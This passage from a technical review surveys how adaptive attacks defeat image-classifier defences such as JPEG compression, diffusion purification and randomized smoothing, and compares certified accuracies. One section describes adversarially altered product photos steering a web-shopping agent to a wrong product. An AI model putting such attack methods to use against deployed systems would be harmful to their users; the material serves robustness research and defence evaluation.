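Attacks provide the only evidence about robustness beyond the certified radius and for defences without a certificate. A successful attack shows that a defence cannot reliably withstand perturbations of that size, but a failed one may mean only that the attack was too weak. When researchers retested input-side defences using attackers who knew how the defence worked, JPEG compression and most defences that optimise the image lost nearly all their apparent benefit. Diffusion purification kept some robustness, but much less than its designers had reported.

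For the same classifier and the same perturbation size, true robustness lies somewhere between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

### Compression and other simple transformations

In 2017, Guo and colleagues considered JPEG compression effective, but their attacker did not know about the defence. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), Shin and Song bypassed JPEG compression entirely the same year, once they could compute gradients through it.

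In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner pointed out more generally that rounding, compression and random changes can hide the gradient an attacker would follow without removing the adversarial examples. They adapted their attacks to each defence and circumvented transformations that had looked robust.

SHIELD, a defence from 2018, shows how much a defence's success can depend on what the attacker knows. It compresses different blocks of an image at randomly chosen JPEG qualities and takes a majority vote over four networks trained on compressed images. Its designers first assumed that the attacker knew only the type of network. Such attacks lowered accuracy by 16%, compared with 57% without the defence. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), who included some of the designers, tested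 it against an attacker with full knowledge who could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked ImageNet images correctly. It assigned 643 of the 1,000 to the attacker's target, the class it had rated least likely. Training the four networks separately, instead of starting them all from the same pretrained network, reduced the 643 to 489.

Like randomized smoothing, SHIELD makes random changes to the image and takes a vote. But each block has only a few possible compressed versions, and a small change to the image can alter all of them.

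### Optimising the image or the network for each input

Many later defences solve a new optimisation problem for each image. Some alter the image before the network processes it, and others adjust the network itself. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of them on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 images. The attacker had full access to the defence and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 2/255 for the defence that corrects activations. The table gives accuracy under attack and running time relative to the same network without the defence.

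| Defence | Running time | Designers' figure | Retest | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Pushing the image away from every class at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Cleaning guided by a detector of attacks | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Cleaning guided by a self-supervised network | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
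| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Making predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| A single learned correction step | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Correcting activations inside the network | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Denoising with an energy-based model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine figures fell. The first four defences in the table were added to already robust, adversarially trained networks, and scored 1.0 to 5.5 points lower than those networks did alone. With 1,000 images, differences of one or two points could be due to chance, so only the detector-guided method clearly did harm. The largest gain came from the energy-based model, a network that assigns low scores to natural images. It raised an ordinary classifier from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarially trained networks in the same table reached 49% to 67% without any image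 processing.

Several designers had overestimated their defences because they computed attacks on the network alone and then passed the attacked images through the defence. AutoAttack made this worse because it returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network, so researchers who ran it on a robust network and reused the output were testing mostly clean images. For the differential-equation layer, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues made sure that every image was actually perturbed, accuracy fell to 52.2%, although they still computed the perturbations on the network alone.

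Slow defences are also hard to test thoroughly. An attack needs many evaluations of the whole system, and some of these defences take hundreds of times as long to run as the network they protect. Designers may then run only a short attack, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues proposed the anti-adversary layer in 2022. It alters the received image in two gradient steps to make the network more confident in the class it initially predicts. This is meant to cancel attacks that work by lowering that confidence. They reported 79.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained network that classified 88.0% of clean images correctly.

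Croce's group point out that making a network more confident in its prediction does not change the prediction. If t is the layer and f the network, then

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every image x, apart from rare numerical errors. Every adversarial example for the network alone is therefore an adversarial example for the defended network too. The layer can only mislead attacks that rely on confidence scores, because it makes the scores high almost everywhere.

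The retest confirmed this. An attack that used only the predicted class, and no scores, left 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Adversarial examples computed on the network alone lowered both figures to 63.7%. The designers had also tried attacks of the first kind and measured 86.0% with and without the layer. That is so close to the accuracy on clean images that their attacks had probably not run properly or for long enough.

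The same equation shows what the layer can add to randomized smoothing. If the layer runs on each noisy copy, every copy gets the same vote as it would without the layer, so the certified radius doesn't change. If it runs on the received image before the noise is added, it may reinforce the attacker's choice, unlike preemptive robustification, and the certificate has to account for how far the layer moves the image.

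### Diffusion purification with exact gradients

Diffusion purification adds noise to the received image, removes it over many denoising steps and classifies the result. Denoised smoothing is a related defence with certified robustness. Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier, in 2022 and reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255.

Their attack used approximate gradients because computing exact ones through all the denoising steps needed too much memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) reduced the memory requirement in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* and repeated the tests with exact gradients.

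| Purifier | Dataset and limit per value | First reported | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| Energy-based model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.9% | 6.1% |
| DiffPure with a ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 510 images and the ImageNet figures from only 100, so the ImageNet figures have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Du's group trained a new version of the energy-based model with smoother activation functions. It kept 49.8% accuracy under the older approximate attack, close to the published figure, so switching to the new version explains little of the drop to 6.1%.

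Testing a defence only with approximate gradients can greatly overstate its accuracy. The same DiffPure system kept 86.1% accuracy when attacked with one common gradient approximation, but only 41.8% when attacked with exact gradients.

Evaluations can also understate the accuracy of a random defence. A classifier behind a random purifier may misclassify an attacked image on one run and classify it correctly on most others. If the evaluator counts the attack as a success after a single failure, the measured accuracy is too low. The published accuracy of DiffPure under an earlier attack was 46.9%, but it was 61.6% when Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 runs for each attacked image. They averaged over 50 runs for their own attack too, so the lower accuracy they report for it does not depend on lucky draws. For a random defence, accuracy under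 attack is a reliable upper limit only if the evaluator states how the runs produce a single answer and tests that answer.

Their tests with an l2 limit can be compared with certificates. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet kept 77.6% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.5. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet of Carlini and colleagues, with a one-step diffusion denoiser, had a certified accuracy of 63.8% at the same radius. The two systems differ, so these figures do not give both an upper and a lower bound on the robustness of either, but they suggest a gap of roughly 14 points between the two kinds of evidence. The ImageNet attacks cannot be compared in this way, because a change of 4/255 in every value has an l2 norm of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the certification results for denoiser-based stacks.

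### Compression that invents realistic detail

Compression can also serve as a purifier. Learned compression models differ from JPEG in how they fill in what they discard. Some are trained only to stay close to the original pixels. Others are also trained to produce realistic images, so they may replace the lost texture of leaves with new texture that looks like leaves. Räber and colleagues attacked both kinds on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier.

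Under attacks that changed the input by up to 4/255, accuracy was 5.2% with JPEG. With CRDR, a learned model with an adjustable level of realism, it was 16.3% at the low setting and 34.5% at the high one. The researchers conclude that realism makes a defence inherently harder to attack.

Their own longer attacks weaken this conclusion. The main experiments used ten attack steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, accuracy at the high setting fell from 36.1% with 10 steps to 20.8% with 100 and 19.2% with 400. At the low setting it fell from 16.2% to 7.7%. Realism still helped, and the small change between 100 and 400 steps suggests that adding more steps alone would not reduce accuracy much further. With changes of up to 8/255, however, accuracy at the high setting was only 6.5% after 400 steps.

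Another model in the study looked far more robust than it was. Under a direct attack it kept about 79% accuracy, even when the attacker could change each value by up to 16/255. Changes that large should do much more damage than small ones, so the constant accuracy suggested that the attack had no useful gradient. Replacing the gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result. An attack that worked around this problem reduced accuracy to 1.0% with changes of at most 4/255.

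Realistic compression did not help classifiers that were already robust. When Räber's group placed CRDR at its high setting in front of 11 leading adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell for all of them. CRDR's reconstructions lose information, which also lowers accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-50 classified 61.7% of clean images correctly after CRDR compression and 70.3% after JPEG.

### An agent that reads web pages

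The newest test uses complete web pages instead of single photographs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that looks at a shop page with five products and picks the one the user wants. The attacker supplies the photo of a wrong product and alters it to make the agent pick that product. The changes can be as large as 64/255, which is visible, but people could still recognise the products. Without an attack or a defence, the agent chose correctly on 93% of pages.

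| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Against an informed attacker, the agent did worse with JPEG than by guessing at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The diffusion purifiers did much better. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier adds more noise to the parts of the page that most affect the model's output and less to the rest. The version in the last row, which adds more noise to the rest, lost 5.3 points of accuracy on clean pages, compared with 3.0 for the standard version.

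Lin and colleagues describe the figures for informed attackers as upper bounds. Their attack faced fresh random noise at every step and averaged over only two draws. They tested 60 pages, so the 95% interval for the 80.8% figure runs from 70.8% to 90.0%. The task also favours the defender, because the attacker could not alter the photo of the right product.

The study also tested purifiers that estimate how much noise they need from the page they receive. At equal accuracy on clean pages, purifiers with a fixed noise level kept 75.0% accuracy against an unaware attacker, while those with an estimated level kept 56.7%. The estimate hardly changed under attack because the perturbations looked like ordinary image content. A noise level that depends on the received image also invalidates the usual smoothing certificate, which is another reason to prefer a fixed level.

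These attacks are far larger than existing certificates cover. A product photo in the experiment had 176 by 176 pixels, and changing every value by 64/255 gives an l2 norm of about 76. To certify that radius with 100,000 votes, smoothing would need a noise level of at least 20, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### Do some purifiers remain hard to attack?

DiffPure had 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the exact-gradient attack, and realistic compression had 19% on ImageNet after hundreds of attack steps. An ordinary classifier has almost no accuracy under such attacks, so these purifiers provide some protection against the attacks tried so far.

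The strongest recent claim is in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), which reports 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255, about 2 points more than the best earlier work. Earlier purifiers use little noise because heavy noise destroys the content of the image. NADD uses more, then repeatedly corrects the denoised image to keep it at a moderate distance from the received one. An image too close to the received one might keep the attacker's changes, and one too far from it might show something else. The purifier needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so the researchers could compute gradients through the whole process. That removes the main weakness of the original DiffPure tests, although DiffPure's reported ImageNet accuracies were also above 40% before Du's group retested it. NADD's correction relies on the received image, so it could not simply be added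 to a smoothed classifier.

Keeping the purifier secret offers little protection. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on one simple diffusion purifier and tried the attacked images on eight others, including filters, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier under test. With changes of up to 4/255, the attacks succeeded on 58% to 96% of the 500 ImageNet images that the systems had originally classified correctly. The average was 79.5%, slightly below the published 80.4%, which includes a classifier with no purifier.

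DiffPure failed on 63.6% of these images, compared with only 6.0% under an ordinary attack on the classifier alone. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier from the web-page study failed on 69.6%. The web-page task was different, but this result is a reason to doubt that the purifier's high accuracy there would survive a better attack. The choice of the first purifier mattered a great deal, since attacks computed on a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Purifiers that remove similar things from an image seem to leave similar weaknesses, so switching randomly between them would add less security than a defender might expect.

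Adversarially trained classifiers did better in the same study. Direct attacks on them with the same limit succeeded on 14% to 42% of the images. These attacks used only ten steps, so stronger ones would succeed more often, but they had full access to the network, unlike the attacks on the purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues call their 44.2% a record for adversarial training as well as purification. The most robust of these classifiers still labelled 86% of its images correctly under attack, which is hard to reconcile with that claim, even though the set contained only images it had classified correctly before the attack.

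### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

Attacks can show how far a smoothed classifier's robustness extends beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues, with full knowledge of the network, could often change the classifier's answer with a perturbation only about twice the certified radius.

Attackers who can only send images and read the answers need much larger perturbations. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, ran three such black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The average perturbation was at least 30 times as large as the certified radius. Most of the difference from Cohen's result is probably because the attackers had limited information, although the studies also used different networks and noise levels.

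The settings that worked best against these attacks were almost the opposite of those that produce large certificates. A noise level (σ) of 0.05 reduced accuracy by about 3% and was enough to hinder the attackers. Raising it to 0.15 reduced accuracy by about 12% and made the classifier hardly any more robust. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 0.19, so a defender who wanted a useful certificate would reject this setting.

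Training on noisy images improved the certificates but did not help against the attacks. A network trained this way and smoothed at σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.15, but under attack the two were about equally robust and equally accurate. Against one of the three attacks, the noise-trained network did worse than an unsmoothed ResNet-50. Larger certified radii therefore do not reliably predict better resistance to black-box attacks.

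Using fewer votes also made the attacks harder, although it makes certificates smaller. All three attacks search for the boundary between two classes. Near that boundary the vote is almost even, so a system that uses few votes often gives different answers to the same image, which misleads the search.

This protection is less dependable than a certificate. Changing the number of votes does not move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier, so the adversarial examples stay where they are. An attacker with a copy of the network does not need the system's answers, and one with a larger query budget could average them. Maho and colleagues also note that, to succeed reliably, an attacker must go slightly past the boundary, where the wrong class has a clear lead. With 100 votes and a required success rate of 80%, the extra distance is only about a tenth of σ, or 0.016 at σ = 0.15.

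### A certificate for the wrong class

A certificate applies to the image the system receives. If an attacker has already changed that image enough to move it into the region of another class, the system can certify the wrong answer. The certificate is still correct, because it guarantees only that no small further change will alter the prediction.

Hong and Hong measured the effect by attacking images before certification, with changes of up to 16/255 per value and ten attack steps. They do not name the dataset for this experiment, but the baseline figures match those of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet at σ = 1.0. The table gives the certified accuracy of that baseline.

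| Images | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Attacked before certification | 30% | 19% | 10% | 6% |

The attack lowered certified accuracy by 14 points at radius 0 and halved it at radius 3.0. The classifier either misclassified or abstained on the images lost at radius 0, and the experiment does not separate the two. A ten-step attack is fairly weak, so a stronger one would probably lower certified accuracy further.

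These results do not contradict the theorem, because on ImageNet the attack could move an image by an l2 distance of about 24, far beyond any radius certifiable at σ = 1.0. A system that receives only the attacked image cannot check how far it is from the original. A large certified radius is no evidence that the image is clean, because it measures only how stable the answer is, and an attacker can aim for a stable wrong answer.

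Hong and Hong's own method, which lets a network choose the noise for each image, fell from 57% to 40% at radius 0. They describe it as more robust to such attacks because its relative losses were smaller at most radii. But it lost more points than the baseline at radius 0 (17 compared with 14), and its relative loss was larger at radius 0.5 (39% compared with 37%). The comparison also treats the method's certificates as valid, although they do not cover the running system.

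## Comparing the studies: metrics, confounds, cost and false certificates

The highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 is 78%, from a system with a diffusion denoiser, compared with 56% for adversarially trained smoothing without a denoiser. The two systems also differ in classifier size and training data, so the gap does not measure what the denoiser adds. More closely matched comparisons on CIFAR-10 suggest that a denoiser adds roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when both systems use adversarial training. Certification is so slow that the ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images or fewer. Some proposed ways to speed it up weaken or remove the guarantee.

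### A stronger baseline without a denoiser

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on randomly noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, instead trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. This is the SmoothAdv method. For each training image, it searches within a set distance for the image x′ that maximises

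−log((1/m) Σ F(x′ + δᵢ))

where F is the base classifier's probability for the true class and δ₁ to δₘ are samples of the smoothing noise, between one and eight of them in training. The network then trains on x′ with the same noise added. Certification works as before.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. Cohen's group had suggested taking the logarithm of each copy's probability first, but that attack was ineffective. In that attack, one copy whose probability falls to 0.0001 counts as much as 13 copies whose probabilities fall to 0.5, although the vote depends on how many copies change class.

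SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10, with the same architectures. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier did noticeably worse.

### Results at matched radii

The next table compares these baselines with the main denoiser-based stacks. The custom denoiser is the white-box version from 2020, one-step diffusion comes from Carlini's group, and worst-copy training comes from Hedayatnia's group. "Extra data" refers to data used to train the classifier. Brackets give the noise level, and results without brackets use the best of several levels. A dash marks a blank entry.

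| Dataset | Method | Classifier | Extra data | Images × votes | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noise training | ResNet-50 | No | 500 × 100,000 | 49% (0.25) | 37% (0.50) | 19% (1.00) |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | ResNet-50 | No | 500 × 100,000 | 56% (0.25) | 43% (0.50) | 28% (1.00) |
| ImageNet | Custom denoiser | ResNet-50 | No | – | 33% | 14% | – |
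| ImageNet | One-step diffusion | BEiT, 305 million parameters | Yes | 1,000 × 10,000 | 71.1% (0.25) | 54.3% (0.50) | 29.5% (1.00) |
| ImageNet | DensePure | Same BEiT | Yes | 500 × 10,000 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | Worst-copy training | BEiT, 87 million parameters | Yes | 100 × 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise training | ResNet-110 | No | 10,000 × 100,000 | 43% | 22% | 7% |
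| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | ResNet-110 | No | 10,000 × 100,000 | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv with unlabelled images | ResNet-110 | Yes | 10,000 × 100,000 | 63% | 40% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step diffusion, fine-tuned | Wide-ResNet | No | 10,000 × 100,000 | 63.8% | 36.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step diffusion, fine-tuned | Vision transformer | Yes | 10,000 × 100,000 | 65.5% | 35.5% | – |
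| CIFAR-10 | DensePure | Vision transformer | Yes | 500 × 100,000 | 64.6% | 37.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-copy training | ResNet-110 | No | 500 × – | 62.8% | 46.6% | – |

The 43% for SmoothAdv on ImageNet comes from a comparison in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). DensePure's test-set size of 500 images is inferred from its published percentages, which are all multiples of 0.2.

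### How much the denoiser contributes

The fairest comparison uses one architecture throughout. Five results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, none with extra classifier data, come close to that.

| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 43% | 22% |
| Ready-made, behind a diffusion denoiser | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 58% | 38% |
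| Fine-tuned on random denoised copies | 57.0% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the worst denoised copies | 62.8% | 46.6% |

Putting a denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier gave about the same accuracy as training the classifier on noisy images, and it avoided retraining. The denoiser helped more when the classifier was also trained on its output. With random noise in training, it added 14 points at radius 0.5 and 21 at radius 1.0. With adversarial training on both sides of the comparison, it added 5 and 9 points at those radii. The results with a denoiser have a standard error of about 2 points.

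Even these comparisons are not exact. The noise-trained baseline depends on the training recipe. When Sun and colleagues trained with four noisy copies of each image, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 50%, which halves the 14-point gain. The denoiser also makes the system much larger. The diffusion model in Carlini's CIFAR-10 stack has 50 million parameters, about 30 times as many as a ResNet-110, and none of these studies tested a noise-trained classifier with that many parameters.

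A larger classifier helps mainly when it isn't fine-tuned. In Carlini et al.'s CIFAR-10 experiments, the off-the-shelf vision transformer beat the Wide-ResNet by 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, though it had also been trained on more data. After fine-tuning on denoised images, its lead shrank to 1.7 points, and at radius 1.0 the Wide-ResNet was slightly ahead.

Salman and colleagues measured the effect of extra data separately, by adding unlabelled images to SmoothAdv training or by first training the network on ImageNet. Either change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25. The gains were 4 to 5 points at radius 0.5 and at most 2 points at radius 1.0. With unlabelled images, SmoothAdv matched the ready-made diffusion stack with the vision transformer at radius 0.5 and beat it by 8 points at radius 1.0.

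The ImageNet results can't be broken down in the same way. With a ResNet-50, the custom denoiser of 2020 did worse than either kind of training. The later stacks use BEiT, and none of the studies in the table trained a BEiT on noisy images without a denoiser. One-step diffusion leads SmoothAdv by 15 points at radius 0.5, but the classifier could account for much of that lead, since BEiT is about 13 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on clean images. The extra steps of DensePure are easier to assess because Xiao's group ran both versions with the same models and found an average gain of about 7 points.

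### Choosing the best result for each radius

Each row in the main table uses a separately chosen noise level for each radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in a row. For example, the version of Carlini's stack that does best at radius 2.0 certifies only 50.0% at radius 0.5. The gap between methods remains when the noise level is fixed. At a noise level of 0.50, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 46% with noise training and 67.8% with one-step diffusion.

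Some studies vary more than the noise level when selecting their best models. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 study also varied the size and type of attack, the number of attack steps and the number of noise samples, giving 640 combinations. Its published figures come from the best model at each radius. Sun's comparison uses one SmoothAdv network per noise level, and the best of these reaches 33.7% at radius 1.0, compared with the published 38%.

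Copying figures from one paper to another can introduce further errors. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the certified accuracy of plain smoothing on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, as 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5. The other entries in the two plain-smoothing rows also match the original only if their radii are doubled, so the columns have probably shifted. The same table gives several smoothing baselines positive accuracy at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25. By the standard formula, certifying an image at that radius would take about 7 billion noisy samples, all classified the same way.

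### Why average certified radius misleads

Many studies rank methods by average certified radius (ACR). Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found that seven claimed the best ACR to date but did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

A few easy images can dominate the average certified radius (ACR), because the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) grows very fast as the vote share pA approaches 1. Raising the share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, slightly more than raising it from 0 to 0.76. Suppose two systems classify ten images at σ = 1 with 100,000 votes per image. The first gets all ten right with 75% of the votes, so every radius is about 0.66, and so is the ACR. The second gets eight images wrong but gets every vote right on the other two. Those two images each have a radius of 3.81, so the second system's ACR is 0.76, higher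 than the first's despite the eight errors.

The ranking can also change with the number of votes. Sun's group compare two classifiers on a test set with two equally common classes. One always returns the same class, and the other gives the right class 90% of the votes on every image. At σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 votes (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756) and the higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

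They also prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR given unlimited votes. This matters less on real benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes and 100,000 votes, a constant classifier's ACR is at most 0.38σ, far below that of any trained network.

The preference for easy images does affect trained networks. Sun and colleagues designed a training method to exploit it. Partway through training, the method drops the images on which the network does badly. It then uses the easier images more often and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest ACR of the methods they compared at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.562 with noise training to 0.760, while standard accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. On ImageNet, the method recovered 85 to 97% of the ACR gains of earlier training methods.

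A higher ACR can still reflect useful progress. In the same experiment, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, which would help a defender who needs that radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of vote shares over the test images. The distribution also shows how a system would perform with a different number of votes.

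Their criticism weakens results reported only as ACR, such as the gain of up to 17% from ensembles behind a denoiser. It does not undermine the 10% gain from flips and crops, because certified accuracy in that case rose at every radius.

### The cost of certification

*RRISE* calculates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 votes each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the certification time that Cohen and colleagues reported.

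Adding a diffusion model sharply increases the compute needed. At the speed that Zhang's group measured, one-step denoising of the full validation set would take about 7,800 GPU-hours for a tenth of the votes. DensePure at its full setting would take about 3 million GPU-hours. These comparisons are rough because the hardware differs, but the compute required explains why the test sets are small.

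Some methods reduce certification time while preserving the guarantee. Voráček's method stops sampling once there are enough votes to decide the result. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares it with ordinary certification on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. Voráček's method took 24.9 seconds per image instead of 123.5, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.6% instead of 45.4%. Certifying in stages, as Horváth's group did, also preserves the guarantee. Neither method depends on the base classifier, so both should work with a denoiser.

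### Shortcuts that weaken the guarantee

Laplace-bridged smoothing replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise, which makes the class scores approximately Gaussian. It then models the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Sampling from it is very fast and gives the vote share for the usual formula. Certification took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and on a Raspberry Pi, a low-cost computer, one network ran 494 times as fast.

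The confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. A theorem in the paper bounds part of this difference when the scores vary little, but the theorem's bound contains an unknown constant, and the radius calculation does not use it.

The published results suggest a large difference between the calculation and actual votes. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, actual votes at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0. The calculation certified 85.4% and 75.2% at the same radii. If both rows describe the same network, as the set-up suggests, then for at least 77% of all the images the calculation reports a correct majority that 100,000 real votes do not support. The linear approximation holds for small noise, but noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28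 on CIFAR-10. The calculated figures are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, so the main table leaves them out.

Surrogate estimators train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. The first, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), had no safeguard against prediction errors. It overestimated the radius on 19 to 23% of the CIFAR-10 test images, by an average of 27 to 37%.

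*RRISE* adds a safety margin. On a separate set of images, it measures how far the surrogate's top probability q exceeds a lower bound computed from real votes. It picks a margin m large enough to cover most of these errors and reports the radius

σΦ⁻¹(q − m)

On four datasets, the surrogate's share of images with a correct answer and a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from ordinary sampling. The surrogate needs one pass through the network instead of 10,000 votes, and it takes 50,000 to 100,000 images for the compute saved to exceed the compute used to train it.

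Those experiments allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. In ordinary smoothing, the failure rate applies to each image separately and comes only from unlucky noise samples. With a surrogate, it is an average over future images, and the errors are repeatable, so an adversary can look for images on which the surrogate overestimates robustness. The guarantee also requires new images to resemble the calibration images statistically, and attacked images may not.

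The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* address this last problem. A quick test, such as a threshold on the network's confidence on one noisy copy, determines whether to approve a prediction. The defender sets the threshold so that the test approves adversarially flipped predictions at most 5% of the time, on average over future images. The calibration accounts for the perturbation, so only the original images have to resemble the calibration set. The guarantee doesn't apply to any individual image, and the errors may be concentrated in a single class.

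On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 votes approved 70.1% of images. The proxy approved 56.1% with a single pass, plus 50 votes to choose the class, and was 39 times as fast overall as ordinary smoothing. A version that used ordinary certification for images the proxy did not approve reached 72.4% but was only 2.4 times as fast.

### Certificates that are wrong or misleading

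Sampling error is the best-understood source of false certificates, and α usually limits its probability to 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* argues that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The claim about copies is too strong, because a much smaller α reduces the radius only slightly with the same number of copies.

Computer arithmetic can break the theorem's assumption that noise is continuous, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose the software produces noise only in multiples of some tiny step. A pixel's noisy values then lie on a grid, and an adversary who shifts the pixel by half a step moves them all to a different grid. A base classifier that read the last digits could then change its answer on every noisy copy, even though the certificate rules this out. A trained network is unlikely to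 do this, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier. Rounding each noisy copy to a much coarser grid should hide most of this difference, and the theorem allows any transformation applied after the noise.

Poor random numbers cause larger errors. If a faulty generator repeats itself after 1,000 noisy copies, 100,000 unanimous votes contain only 1,000 independent ones. The system then reports a radius of 3.81σ when 1,000 votes justify only 2.46σ. If the noise is 10% weaker than the σ used to calculate the radius, every radius is about 11% too large. An attacker who can predict the noise samples can also design a perturbation for exactly those samples. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly states the necessary assumption that the system draws fresh noise for every query and the adversary cannot know it in advance.

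A correct certificate can also mislead. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. They add that users who hear "guarantee" may drop other protections, although the usual certificates do not cover rotated images, tampering with the training data or theft of the model.

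Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works if the attacker's perturbation is known to be smaller than the certified radius. The disagreement is about how often a defender can know that. A defender could plausibly know it when the attacker has to keep changes invisible and the radius covers all invisible changes, but current ImageNet radii are too small to cover them all.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them which distances they don't need to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This should help against attackers who can only send queries, but anyone with a copy of the network can compute the certificates themselves.

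### Certificates without sampling

*LipNeXt* uses no noise. Its layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and other operations that cannot increase them. The class scores therefore change by no more than the image does, and the gap between the top two scores gives a certified radius after a single pass, with no failure probability.

The largest model has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet it certified 22.4% of images at radius 1.0, with a standard accuracy of 41.0%. A second model, trained for the smaller radius of 0.14, certified 41.2% at that radius and had a standard accuracy of 57.0%. Smoothing certified many more images at both radii. At radius 1.0, SmoothAdv certified 43% with a ResNet-50, and the ready-made diffusion stack certified 54.3%. At radius 0.14, the smoothing baseline in the proxy study certified 56.1%.

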